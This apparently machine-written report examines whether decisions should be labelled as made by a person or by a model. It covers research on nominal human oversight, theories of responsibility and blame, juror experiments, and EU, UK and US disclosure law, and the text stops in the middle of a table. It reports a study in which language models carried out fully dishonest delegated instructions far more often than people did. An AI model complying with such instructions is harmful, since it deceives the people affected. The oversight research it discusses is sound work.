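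### Checking after a machine

A label can also affect the next reviewer, who learns from it that a person or a model has already checked the work. People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this happens when the partner is a robot.

The 42 participants, all students, searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects such as scratches and bad soldering. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the participant moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record which parts each person uncovered. Half worked alone, and the other half received pictures on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80.

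People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of the boards, took about the same time, and gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people who worked after the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in.

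This result weakens the case for relying on the evidence of review discussed earlier. A log of how long each person looked and what they opened would have shown two equally careful groups, and only the planted defects revealed the difference. However, the sample was small, and the result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction.

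The effect also occurs with human partners. In an earlier experiment with chemical products, which Cymek and colleagues describe, people who saw that the colleague before them made almost no mistakes checked less over time and missed more. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that researchers have not found this loafing when the partner is moderately reliable, and that people may even work harder to make up for a poor one. The second person's effort seems to depend on how good they think the first person is.

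The label could therefore help or harm the finance clerk at the shop. If "approved by a person" makes the clerk assume that Dana looked at the photograph, the clerk may check less where checking is most needed. If the label included Dana's actual error rate, the clerk might check more. Hiding the earlier approval completely would prevent this loafing, but the clerk would then have to examine every refund equally.

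### Policies that require a human

Many governments have responded to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. A policy that relies on ineffective oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review both.

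The 13.6% figure is evidence of the first flaw in a setting that Green didn't study. The testers faced long series of technical prompts about work they didn't care about, so the result doesn't prove that no person can oversee a machine. A judge who spends an hour with a risk score is doing a different job and may fail for different reasons.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight fails easily and that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they treat this as a design problem. In their framework, an organisation assigns oversight deliberately, trains people for it, and spreads it over several layers. One person may correct single outputs as they appear, while another watches for patterns over weeks and has the system retrained. At the shop, Dana might do more good by studying a month of the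 model's approvals and finding that it accepts forged courier receipts than by approving each refund. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, which is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. Their paper offers a framework and a list of open questions, but doesn't test whether organisations that follow the framework do better.

Another proposal is to direct people's attention to cases where the model is uncertain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of doing this under UK law. The system can withhold its prediction and leave the person to decide alone, or it can show the prediction with a yellow flag. They prefer the flag on legal grounds, partly because models are often less certain about minority groups, and withholding predictions would mean slower and less consistent decisions for members of those groups. They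 don't claim that the flag leads to better decisions, since people often struggle to interpret information about uncertainty.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigned reviewers to be told that either a person or a model had approved the same set of actions, then compared how many bad actions each group stopped. We found no such trial elsewhere. The X-ray study comes closest, but its physicians were using advice to make a diagnosis, not checking someone else's approval.

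A researcher could run such a trial in two ways. The first is to attach the labels at random to identical commands, which would isolate their effect on attention but would deceive some reviewers. The second is to use real approvals by people and by a classifier, and show the true labels to only half of the reviewers. This would measure how useful disclosure is in practice, because reviewers could use the labels to decide where to look.

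A study with about 530 reviewers in each of two groups would be no larger than what Anthropic has already done, and would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in refusals of dangerous commands from 13.6% to 20%. The researcher would also have to count refusals of safe commands, to tell whether reviewers were judging better or were just more suspicious of every command.

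## Responsibility and blame in theory and experiment

In Anthropic's test, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If one of those commands had wiped a customer database, the log would have shown a person's approval, and many readers would have blamed that person. Whether they would be right depends on what makes someone responsible. Philosophers were debating that question about computers long before AI agents existed.

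### Many hands and the computer as scapegoat

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper she co-wrote, revisit her argument for machine learning. Nissenbaum took her idea of blame from another philosopher, Joel Feinberg. A person is to blame for a harm if something they did caused it and was faulty, and people are accountable when they step forward to answer for such harm. She described four barriers to this:

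| Barrier | What it obscures | Example with a wrongly refused refund |
|---|---|---|
| **Many hands** | Whose action caused the harm | The vendor, the review firm and the shop each did part of the work |
| **Bugs** | Whether anyone did something faulty | The vendor calls the refusal an unavoidable software error |
| **The computer as scapegoat** | Which people should answer | A clerk tells the customer that the system refused the claim |
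| **Ownership without liability** | The owner's duty to answer | The vendor's terms of service disclaim responsibility for errors |

A missing decision-maker label makes the problem of many hands worse. If nobody recorded whether Dana or a model refused the claim, the customer can't establish what caused the refusal, let alone whether anyone was at fault.

But a label can also make the model a scapegoat. Even if "A model refused your claim" is true, the customer may take it to mean that there is nobody to complain to. Yet someone at the shop chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided that no person would check its refusals. Nissenbaum's argument therefore supports labelling the decision only if the label also identifies who is accountable for it.

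Cooper and colleagues combine her account with Bovens's idea of an actor that must explain itself to a forum, and use the result to ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A decision-maker label helps answer the first question but doesn't settle it, because the accountable party may be someone who did not directly cause the harm, such as a company officer with the authority to explain it or the money to pay for it.

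Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, disputes the idea that computers are less accountable than people. When a chatbot harms its users, the public knows which company to condemn and the company can change the program, but nobody can do the same with thousands of anonymous people who harm each other online. This is a fair point about ChatGPT, but it assumes that people know a program was involved. A customer who receives a refusal signed "the refunds team" doesn't know there is a program to complain about.

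### When nobody controls the machine

Even a complete record of who did what may leave nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it is just to hold someone responsible only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between actions.

With ordinary machines, the manufacturer hands control to the user by explaining how the product will behave. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could have expected that.

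A machine that learns after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since installation. Matthias thinks nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

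In a footnote, Matthias considers whether a human approver could close the gap. His example is software that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software is meant for remote areas that have no expert. He writes that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it.

A nominal sign-off doesn't solve this problem, though it lets the company keep the machine's speed and put a person's name on every decision. A clerk who has two seconds to decide and no photograph to look at lacks the knowledge that control requires, so by Matthias's test the clerk isn't responsible. The signature makes it harder to see that nobody is responsible.

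Matthias's argument also gives a reason for the label to distinguish fixed rules from models. An investigator can read a rule and trace it to its author, but has to test a neural network to learn what it will do.

It is less clear how large the gap is for today's agent pipelines. The systems in Matthias's best examples keep learning while they work, whereas a shop can use one fixed version of a model and test it on old claims first. He would reply that statistics don't help, since knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't prevent a particular error. That is true, but a shop that uses a model knowing that 3% of its refusals will be wrong has made a choice it can explain. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning but treats this as a separate issue, though it may matter more to a customer who was refused a refund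 for a torn coat.

### Blame for the nearest person

People often blame someone who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from those who designed and managed it.

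One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they hadn't designed the control room or decided to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

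Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The plane's angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again.

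Elish points out that the autopilot had worked correctly according to its certification, which only required it to give the pilots a set amount of time to take over. Much of what went wrong happened in the interaction between the pilots and the software, which no certificate covered, so under the rules only the pilots could have failed.

If the software displayed a request and correctly recorded a click, no component failed, so a log entry reading "approved by a person" leaves only that person to blame. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes operators of Patriot missiles who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often wrong. A record that a human had the final say would have been accurate but unfair to the operators.

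Elish selected famous accidents and examined how people explained them, so her work doesn't establish how often blame falls on the nearest person. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its software indicated to technicians that it had delivered no radiation, so they tried again. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in its headline.

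The technicians may have escaped blame partly because nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the publicity, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the news came out immediately. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's original automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

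If an agent deletes a company's database, people will form opinions about who is to blame before the investigation ends, so the records they see first matter most. The approval log will be one of those records. Claude Code's log can show a developer's email address beside commands that a rule approved, which would make that developer an obvious suspect.

### Laundering in both directions

Elish's crumple zones can form by accident. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham examine what they call agency laundering (also known as responsibility laundering), in which people avoid answering for a decision by bringing in someone or something else.

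In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do so but fears her colleagues' anger, so she appoints a committee of people she knows want the subject gone. When colleagues complain, she says the committee made the decision.

Rubel and colleagues define laundering by five conditions, all of which must hold. The go-between can be a "process, person, or entity", so a company can hide behind a machine or behind a human being. Here are the conditions with an invented example of each:

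| Condition | "The system decided" | "A person approved it" |
|---|---|---|
| **The launderer is responsible for some matter** | The shop's managers are responsible for refunds | The vendor is responsible for the design of its approval software |
| **The launderer gives a go-between a part in causing the outcome** | They let a model refuse claims | It requires a click from Dana on every claim |
| **The launderer credits the go-between with good qualities** | They call the model objective | It calls Dana's click "human oversight" |
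| **This obscures the launderer's own part** | Customers don't learn that managers told the model to cut refunds by a fifth | Customers don't learn that the screen hides the photograph |
| **The launderer therefore fails to account for the outcome** | Customers who ask why hear only about the model | Customers who ask why hear only about Dana |

An accurate label could expose or assist the laundering in either column. The label "model" would reveal the truth if the managers had pretended that Dana refused the claims, but it would help them if they wanted customers to blame the model. In the second column, the label "person" is true and helps the vendor. Readers could detect the laundering there only if the record also included what Dana's screen showed.

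Delegating a decision isn't wrong in itself. In a variation on the example, the head of department sets up the committee because she believes that colleagues should decide together. She says so openly and has nothing else to explain, so this isn't laundering. Likewise, a shop could announce that a model decides claims under $300, give the reason for that limit and say who handles complaints.

Rubel and colleagues also apply their definition to public bodies. The Houston school district used software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers couldn't check their scores, and the district wouldn't correct mistakes because changing one score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court sided with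 them on due process.

The Houston teachers already knew that software had scored them, so they would have learned nothing new from a label disclosing it. They needed somebody at the district to correct errors and to explain why a measure of pupils' progress was a good reason to dismiss a teacher.

When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting, he had seen a computer-generated score that rated Loomis a high risk, but he said that Loomis's conduct and history had led him to a similar conclusion. The state's supreme court accepted this and ruled that judges must have independent reasons for a sentence and that reports containing such scores must carry warnings. Rubel and colleagues consider this a good way to prevent laundering, because the judge remains answerable.

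They also mention that the judge may have taken his conclusion from the score and then, without realising it, found his own reasons to support it. His explanation would then be sincere but would hide the software's influence. A "decided by the judge" label would hide it too. One precaution is to record what the person thinks before showing them the machine's answer. If Dana marks a claim "refund" and changes her mind after seeing the model's recommendation, the record shows what the model contributed.

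Rubel and colleagues add that talk of a responsibility gap can itself be a form of laundering. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns a faster way of walking and injures a child. If the manufacturer says that nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn, it draws attention away from its own decision to sell the robot without testing whether it could knock over a toddler.

But people must agree on who is responsible for what before they can use the definition. Rubel and colleagues accuse Facebook of laundering because its automated system offered advertisers an audience of self-described "Jew haters", and the company replied that it had never intended this. Someone who thinks only the advertisers and users were responsible would reject the accusation. An approval record can help establish who played a part in a decision, but people still have to argue about who should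 answer for it.

### If the organisation is responsible anyway

If the shop wrongly refuses a claim, it owes the customer $240 whether Dana or a model made the mistake. Someone might therefore object that the label is irrelevant, because the organisation is responsible whoever made the decision.

The objection is largely right about compensation, although the details depend on the law. A shop shouldn't be able to use a "model" label to send the customer to the model's supplier for the money.

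But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay for harm overlooks the other parts of responsibility. Even when everyone agrees that the shop should pay, who made the decision matters for several other reasons.

The shop has to find the cause of a mistake before it can fix it. If the plant at Three Mile Island had accepted "human error" as the full explanation for its accident, it might have retrained its operators and left the control room as it was. The presidential commission that investigated called for better-designed controls. If the shop believes that Dana wrongly refused a claim when a model did, it will correct Dana, and the model will keep refusing similar claims. Because a model's mistakes tend to come in clusters, the shop should also check the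 model's other refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

Attribution also affects how the shop treats its staff. It may pay the customer and then blame Dana in her annual review. She needs a record that separates her decisions from those that software made under her account and shows what information she had. Without one, she could become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's decisions, even if the shop has treated its customers impeccably.

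Finally, the customer may want an explanation as well as the money. In the account of responsibility that Rubel and colleagues use, a responsible person should be able to explain their intentions and reasons. Dana can do this for her own decision. If a model made the decision, whoever chose to use it can explain why the shop relied on it, so the customer needs to ask a different person different questions.

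The label can also help the customer choose how to appeal. *Responsibility and automated decision making*, a 2023 article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that a computer can consider only the kinds of information it was built to receive. A customer who returned a coat late because of a funeral may find no place on the online form to explain this. If the label shows that software refused the claim, the customer knows to look for a person who can listen to the explanation.

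An internal record is enough for the shop to trace causes and treat Dana fairly. Only the last two reasons, explanation and appeal, require the shop to tell the customer. None of the reasons requires a label on every trivial decision for every audience.

### Delegation and dishonesty

These theories assume that putting something between a person and an outcome changes how that person behaves or how others judge them. Experiments have tested both effects.

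Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the person who delegates. Participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine and, depending on the experimental condition, instructed it by writing explicit rules (if the die shows 2, report 2), choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

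*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, states that about 95% of participants were honest when they did the reporting themselves. That fell to about 75% when they delegated the reporting to AI with explicit rules, and only 12% to 16% were honest when they gave the AI a goal.

An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the effects held whether delegation was voluntary or mandatory. This suggests that the difference does not arise only because people who want to cheat are more likely to choose delegation.

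The results support the idea behind agency laundering, since people asked for more dishonesty when they didn't have to spell it out. A manager who would never write "refuse valid claims" might be comfortable telling a model to "keep refunds low". The label `decided_by: model` would not reveal this, so an auditor would also need the instruction and the name of the person who gave it.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants give written instructions to people and to language models. Participants didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. The larger difference was that the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

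This gives an auditor a reason besides accuracy to care whether a person or a model approved an action. Dana might object if her manager told her to refuse honest customers, while a model given the same instruction might comply. But Dana would risk her salary by objecting, which the people in the experiment did not. Newer models may also refuse more often than those in a study published in September 2025.

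The experiment supports only half of the theory of laundering. Delegation made it easier for participants to ask for something dishonest, but the experiment did not test whether other people blamed them less because a machine had done the lying. The participants were also gambling small sums on a die roll.

### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with AI

An early study of observers suggests that some people do blame the machine. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students about computer errors. Of these, 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, and 21%, or only six students, consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Nissenbaum's worry about scapegoats was therefore plausible even for people who understood the technology.

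A much larger study, published by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, tested how AI affects the blame a person receives. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

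The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version had no AI. In two versions the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two the AI had found it. One version in each pair also gave the AI's error rate.

Jurors judged the same mistake by a radiologist differently depending on whether AI was used and what it found. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that in the stroke case, 72.9% of jurors held the radiologist liable when AI had found the bleeding, 56.3% when there was no AI, and 50.0% when AI had missed the bleeding too.

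The radiologist therefore got little protection when the AI made the same mistake, and the difference of about six percentage points could be due to chance. The radiologist looked considerably worse when the AI disagreed. These results weakly support the theory that people use computers as scapegoats, and are stronger evidence that they judge a person harshly for overruling one.

The radiologist study fits Elish's theory only in part. The radiologist was the nearest person and took much of the blame. But radiologists are supposed to detect bleeding and, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, this one had the necessary image. Jurors also decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred to blame the hospital or the AI's maker.

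The result matters for approval records because a detailed record can preserve exactly this kind of disagreement. Suppose that Dana and the shop's model disagree about a claim, and that she is right with probability *q*. Let *B*ₒ be the chance that her manager blames her if she overrules the model and is wrong, and *B*_f the chance if she follows the model and it is wrong. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will overrule the model when:

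```
(1 − q) × Bₒ < q × B_f

which means   q > Bₒ / (Bₒ + B_f)
```

If both mistakes brought equal blame, she would overrule the model whenever she was more likely to be right than wrong. With the jurors' figures of 72.9% and 50.0%, she would have to be more than 59% sure. If she were between 50% and 59% sure, she would follow the model against her better judgement. The jurors judged only missed abnormalities, so the exact threshold is just an illustration. But a log of every disagreement could discourage the independence the shop employs her for.

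One remedy is to include the model's error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were less severe towards a radiologist who had disagreed with AI when they knew the AI's error rate. Overruling a system looks less reckless when that system often raises false alarms. The error rates that would help the finance clerk decide what to recheck could therefore also protect Dana when someone later examines her decisions.

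Blame also seems to depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before AI flags it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up study in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a brain bleed that AI had flagged but the radiologist had missed. Jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if they were told that the radiologist had read the scan once without AI and again after AI flagged it, rather than only after the flag. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, notes that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also reduce blame when AI had missed the problem.

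If Dana recorded her opinion before seeing the model's, an honest mistake might therefore be easier to forgive. Recording it first would also take longer, which would remove some of the benefit of having a model.

### Blame in a vignette and in a real dispute

Researchers call such short invented cases vignettes. Vignettes let them change one fact and keep everything else the same, which is impossible in a real lawsuit. But real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses, discuss the case together, and reach a verdict that can cost someone money or end a career. The percentages could be quite different in court, even if the AI's disagreement still counted against the radiologist.

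Vignettes also can't establish who deserves blame. Matthias argues that blaming the lift's manufacturer would be unjust, and that could be true even if every juror blamed it. Similarly, the 72.9% figure shows that radiologists have reason to fear being blamed for overruling AI, but not that overruling it is careless.

These studies are also limited as evidence about disclosure because they gave every participant a reliable account of what the person and the machine had done. A better test would describe one wrongful decision, such as a public office refusing someone a benefit, and vary only the notice about who made it. Some participants would read that an official had decided, some that a model had, and some that an official had approved a model's recommendation. Others would not be told who decided. Each participant would then divide the blame between the official, the manager, the office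 and the software's supplier.

Another group could read that the official approved the recommendation in two seconds. If this group blamed the official as much as participants who read only "approved by an official", that would suggest that evidence of a nominal sign-off does little to protect the person who signed. If the group blamed the manager instead, the office would have a reason to leave the approval time out of its records.

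## What the law requires to be disclosed

No statute in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires companies to label every decision as a person's or a model's. Lawmakers have instead attached duties to certain decisions, mostly those with serious consequences for an individual. Many of these duties do not apply if a person took part, so a company's obligations can depend on whether a human approval was genuine.

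### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

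Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people that they use automated decision-making covered by Article 22, broadly how it works and what it could mean for them. Article 15 lets people request the same information. A company that collects data directly from someone must give this notice when it collects the data, and usually does so in a privacy policy. A customer who accepted the policy in March may therefore get no reminder when a model refuses them in October.

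Suppose the shop sells to a customer in France. Refusing a $240 refund for a torn coat probably doesn't affect most people as seriously as refusing them a loan or a job, so a model could do it without triggering these duties. If the law entitled the customer to the money, they could argue that the refusal has a legal effect, but this is open to dispute.

In a pipeline, one company may produce a result and another may act on it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman who failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

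According to the German court that referred the case, a low credit score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise the credit agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't have the information. The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if no individual invokes it.

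The same reasoning could apply to a pipeline in which a model recommends and a person confirms. If Dana handled loans and refused nearly everyone the model scored badly, a court could treat the score as the decision even if the log named her as the decision-maker. But the judgment doesn't set a rate of agreement above which the score counts as the decision, and a careful reviewer will also usually agree with a model that is nearly always right.

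In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU ruled that a company explaining an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used. Providing only a mathematical formula isn't enough.

### Uber's human reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined whether people had really taken part in decisions to dismiss drivers. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that its software only detected possible fraud initially, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to examine other facts as well as the software's findings.

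The court found that Uber had dismissed three of the drivers by automated means alone. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the other driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had intervened. A written protocol apparently wasn't enough without evidence that someone had followed it.

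This was one of three linked judgments on claims against Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the appeal judges overturned a lower court's finding on human review and considered the reviews little more than a "purely symbolic act".

Uber also argued that explaining its decisions would reveal trade secrets and help people get around its fraud checks. The judges didn't accept this as a reason to withhold everything. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still hadn't given two drivers the required explanation, and the drivers' union ADCU put the resulting penalties at €584,000.

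In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a much larger fine, against Uber, for decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber also told drivers too little about these practices. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch authority didn't have to judge the quality of a human review, as the Amsterdam court had. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and there is no final ruling yet.

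According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the deputy chair of the authority that fined Uber said that a person should have reviewed the deactivations first. An honest notice alone would therefore not have satisfied the authority.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22 of its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the rules changed from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

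When a company makes a significant decision in this way, it must give the person affected information about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This information is about decisions concerning that particular person, so it is closer to a decision-maker label than a general privacy policy notice is.

Parliament did not define "meaningful", though a minister can make regulations for particular cases. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives several criteria for it. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology contain a similar test.

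| What the reviewer needs | UK draft guidance | California's regulations | How Dana could fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Nobody has explained the model's score to her |
| **Information** | Attention to the relevant data and factors | Analysis of the output and other relevant information | Her screen hides the photograph |
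| **Authority** | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Only her manager can overrule the model |
| **Timing** | Review before the company applies the decision | No separate requirement | She sees the claim after the customer gets the refusal |

The ICO adds that occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Dana's Friday checks would therefore count only for the decisions she reviewed before the company applied them. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO advises companies to keep a record of how the person took part in the decision.

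The guidance treats simple fixed rules differently. When a business accepts only certain payment cards, the business has made the decision, and the software that rejects a card only applies it. By that reasoning, the manager who chose the shop's $300 limit made the decision. But software that evaluates a customer's past behaviour makes its own decision, even if a person wrote the formula.

EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that rules limited to decisions without meaningful human involvement leave a "massive loophole" when a person acts solely on the machine's conclusion. The criteria should cover someone who merely passes on that conclusion, but a regulator can apply them only if it can find out what the person did. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that companies apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently. In November 2026 the ICO still described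 its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

California's regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. They apply to significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. Companies must give notice before they use the technology, explain a decision on request and usually offer a way to opt out. The regulations as approved in 2025 give companies already using the technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

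Neither test measures whether the reviewer catches mistakes. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment would probably meet most of these criteria, yet they let most of the dangerous commands through.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. A model that approves coat refunds is not normally high-risk. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

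| Article of the AI Act | What it requires | When it applies to stand-alone systems |
|---|---|---|
| **50(1)** | People who deal directly with an AI system must learn that it is AI, unless this is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| **50(4)** | Readers must learn that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Since 2 August 2026 |
| **14 and 26(2)** | Trained people with authority must be able to oversee a high-risk system and override it | 2 December 2027 |
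| **26(11)** | People must learn that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| **86** | People can request an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly harms them | In practice, probably also 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it relies on the same category of high-risk systems, so people are unlikely to get much use from it before those duties take effect.

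Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the notice and explanation duties for high-risk systems also cover AI that only assists a decision. If a recruiter approved a model's ranking, the candidate would still have the right to learn about the model. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the process.

Under Article 6(3), some systems that only prepare for a decision or improve work a person has already completed are exempt from the high-risk category, unless they profile individuals. A provider could therefore benefit from describing a ranking tool as preparatory, but a tool that ranks people by their personal characteristics would normally count as profiling.

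Article 50(1) applies more widely but covers only the conversation, so it would apply to the shop's support agent but not to the person or model that refused the refund.

### When human review removes a duty

Article 50(4) exempts text that a person has reviewed or that has been under editorial control, provided that a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-generated article without a notice if an editor reviews it and the newspaper accepts responsibility.

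California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about clinical matters, and to explain how to reach a person. Under a similar exception, neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

These exceptions make sense for a doctor who carefully corrects a draft, because the doctor has adopted it as their own advice and a notice that AI wrote it might lead the patient to ignore good advice. But the exceptions also reward companies for claiming human involvement. The National Law Review tells companies that sufficient involvement lets them avoid California's "burdensome compliance activities" for automated decisions.

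Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and pays its reviewers $30 an hour. It can choose between three arrangements (the figures are invented):

| Arrangement | Cost per decision | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Real review lasting ten minutes** | $5.00 | $500,000 |
| **Automation with notices, explanations and appeals** | $1.00 | $100,000 |
| **Nominal sign-off lasting two seconds** | $0.02 | about $1,700 |

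If regulators accepted the click as human involvement, the lender would save about $98,000 a year compared with honest automation. If they rejected it but had only a one-in-50 chance of discovering it each year, the fine would have to exceed about $4.9 million to deter a lender that cared only about money.

Better enforcement wouldn't necessarily produce more human judgement. Once nominal sign-off became too expensive, this lender would choose automation with notices at $1 rather than real review at $5. That is a good result if the law is meant to keep people informed, but not if it is meant to ensure that a person considers each case.

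How well the laws guard against nominal sign-off depends on what they require of the reviewer and who has to prove it.

| Law | What human involvement removes | Protection against nominal sign-off |
|---|---|---|
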